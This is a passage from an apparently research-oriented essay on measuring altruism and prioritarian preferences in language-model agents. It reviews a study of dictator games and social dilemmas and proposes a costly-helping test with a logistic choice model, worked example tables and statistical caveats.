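Similar methods work with language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a model with separate terms for altruism, dislike of unequal payoffs and concern for the environment. The model also estimates how consistently an agent chooses the option it values more, how far ahead it plans, and how often it picks at random. Without these estimates, a careless or short-sighted choice could be mistaken for a selfish or generous one. The agents played against scripted partners, and the prompt disclosed the partners' rules, so the agents didn't have to guess whether a partner would cooperate.

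Their altruism parameter $\theta$ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff. If nothing else matters, an agent should give up $c$ for a benefit $b$ when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}.$$

In dictator games, which are one-off choices about dividing money, all three models tested had a $\theta$ of about 0.5, meaning that they would give whenever the partner gained more than the model lost. In three social dilemmas, $\theta$ was close to zero. At a $\theta$ of 0.05, for instance, an agent would help only if its partner gained at least 19 points for every point the agent gave up. In the same dilemmas, $\theta$ averaged 0.93 for agents instructed to care only about others' payoffs, so the method can detect altruism there. The low values therefore probably reflect how the models chose, and a model's generosity in a dictator game may not predict its behaviour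 in other settings.

Abels and colleagues also varied how much money each player started with and how much each earned from the same choices. Without instructions about what to value, the models gave almost no weight to the gap between the players' payoffs, which suggests they didn't particularly favour poorer partners.

### A test with numbers

A test should ask agents whether to make a fixed gift, rather than how to divide a sum. As *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) explains, an agent that adds up weighted payoffs should keep everything or give everything away. If points are worth the same to both players and $\lambda$ is the weight on the other player's payoff, an agent with $\lambda = 0.9$ keeps them all and one with $\lambda = 1.1$ gives them all away. An even split fits neither, so any weight inferred from it depends on what else the tester assumes. Economists have long used yes-or-no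 choices. In one of Charness and Rabin's games from 2002, which *General Social Agents* (2025) uses to study language models, a person with 600 can give up 300 to raise a passive recipient's payoff from 400 to 700.

Such a test could meet the five requirements for costly helping as follows. For the same piece of work, the helper earns 10 points, a weak recipient 2, an equal one 10 and a strong one 20. The helper can give up $c$ points so that the recipient gains $b$. It makes each decision separately, with no memory of earlier ones, and is told in its prompt that the recipient can't act afterwards and will never learn who helped. This rules out repayment equally for all three recipients. Otherwise, a selfish helper might give more to strong recipients because they could return more.

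The tester offers the helper the chance to give up 1, 2 or 4 points so that a recipient gains 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as many. With three recipients, that makes 54 different offers. Repeating each one 20 times in each of four prompt wordings gives 4,320 decisions. The recipients all have the same neutral name and the same apparent model. Beforehand, the tester checks that the helper keeps points when the only alternative is to throw them away.

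The chance that the helper gives to a recipient of strength $s$ can then be modelled as

$$P_s = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda_s b - c)}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how often the helper picks at random, and $\beta$ is how consistently it otherwise follows its preferences. Each strength has its own weight, $\lambda_s$. The *exchange rate*, $1/\lambda_s$, is the number of points the recipient must gain for each point the helper gives up in order for the helper to give half the time.

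Suppose the exchange rates are 1 for weak recipients, 2 for equal ones and 4 for strong ones, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.5$. When a gift costs 2 points, the helper should give this often:

| Recipient gains | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9% | 21% | 50% | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Equal | 9% | 14% | 21% | 50% | 91% | 95% |
| Strong | 9% | 11% | 14% | 21% | 50% | 91% |

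The helper gives to all three recipients when the benefit is large enough, so a test that only offered 16 points for 2 would miss its preference almost entirely. The preference is clearest in the middle of the table. Other kinds of helper would produce different patterns:

| Pattern | Exchange rate: weak | Equal | Strong | Gifts that benefit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for the weaker | 1 | 2 | 4 | Rare |
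| General generosity | 2 | 2 | 2 | Rare |
| Priority for the stronger | 4 | 2 | 1 | Rare |
| Selfishness | Above 8 | Above 8 | Above 8 | Rare |
| Noise or a fixed habit | None that fits | None that fits | None that fits | As common as useful gifts |

Before fitting an exchange rate, the tester should check how often the helper gives when the gift benefits nobody. If a helper gives 60 percent of the time whatever the recipient gains, the fit will still produce an exchange rate, but it won't be meaningful.

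Small differences between exchange rates take more data to detect. Suppose the rates are 2 for weak recipients and 2.5 for strong ones. When the helper can give up 2 points so that the recipient gains 4, it would give to weak recipients 50 percent of the time and to strong ones 37 percent. Each wording provides 20 trials per recipient, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. On that offer alone, the gap would reach two standard errors only after more than 100 trials per recipient. Fitting all the offers together helps, but extra trials can't correct a result that depends on how the prompt is written. In one of Chen's experiments, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism from 3.8 points to about zero. A tester should therefore fit the exchange rates separately for each wording and trust their order only if it is the same in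 every wording.

A tester can run the same test on a trained agent by varying how many apples each pull delivers in the orchard and how quickly B can pick its own. The agent would have to see the full range of offers during training, or its mistakes might only show that the situation was new to it.

Even a helper that clearly favours the weak recipient could be responding to either poverty or lack of ability, because that recipient is both poorer and less able. To separate the two, the tester could add an able recipient that has lost its earnings and a less able one that has been given 20 points. If the helper's exchange rate is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, it is responding to poverty, and if the rates are reversed, it is responding to lack of ability.
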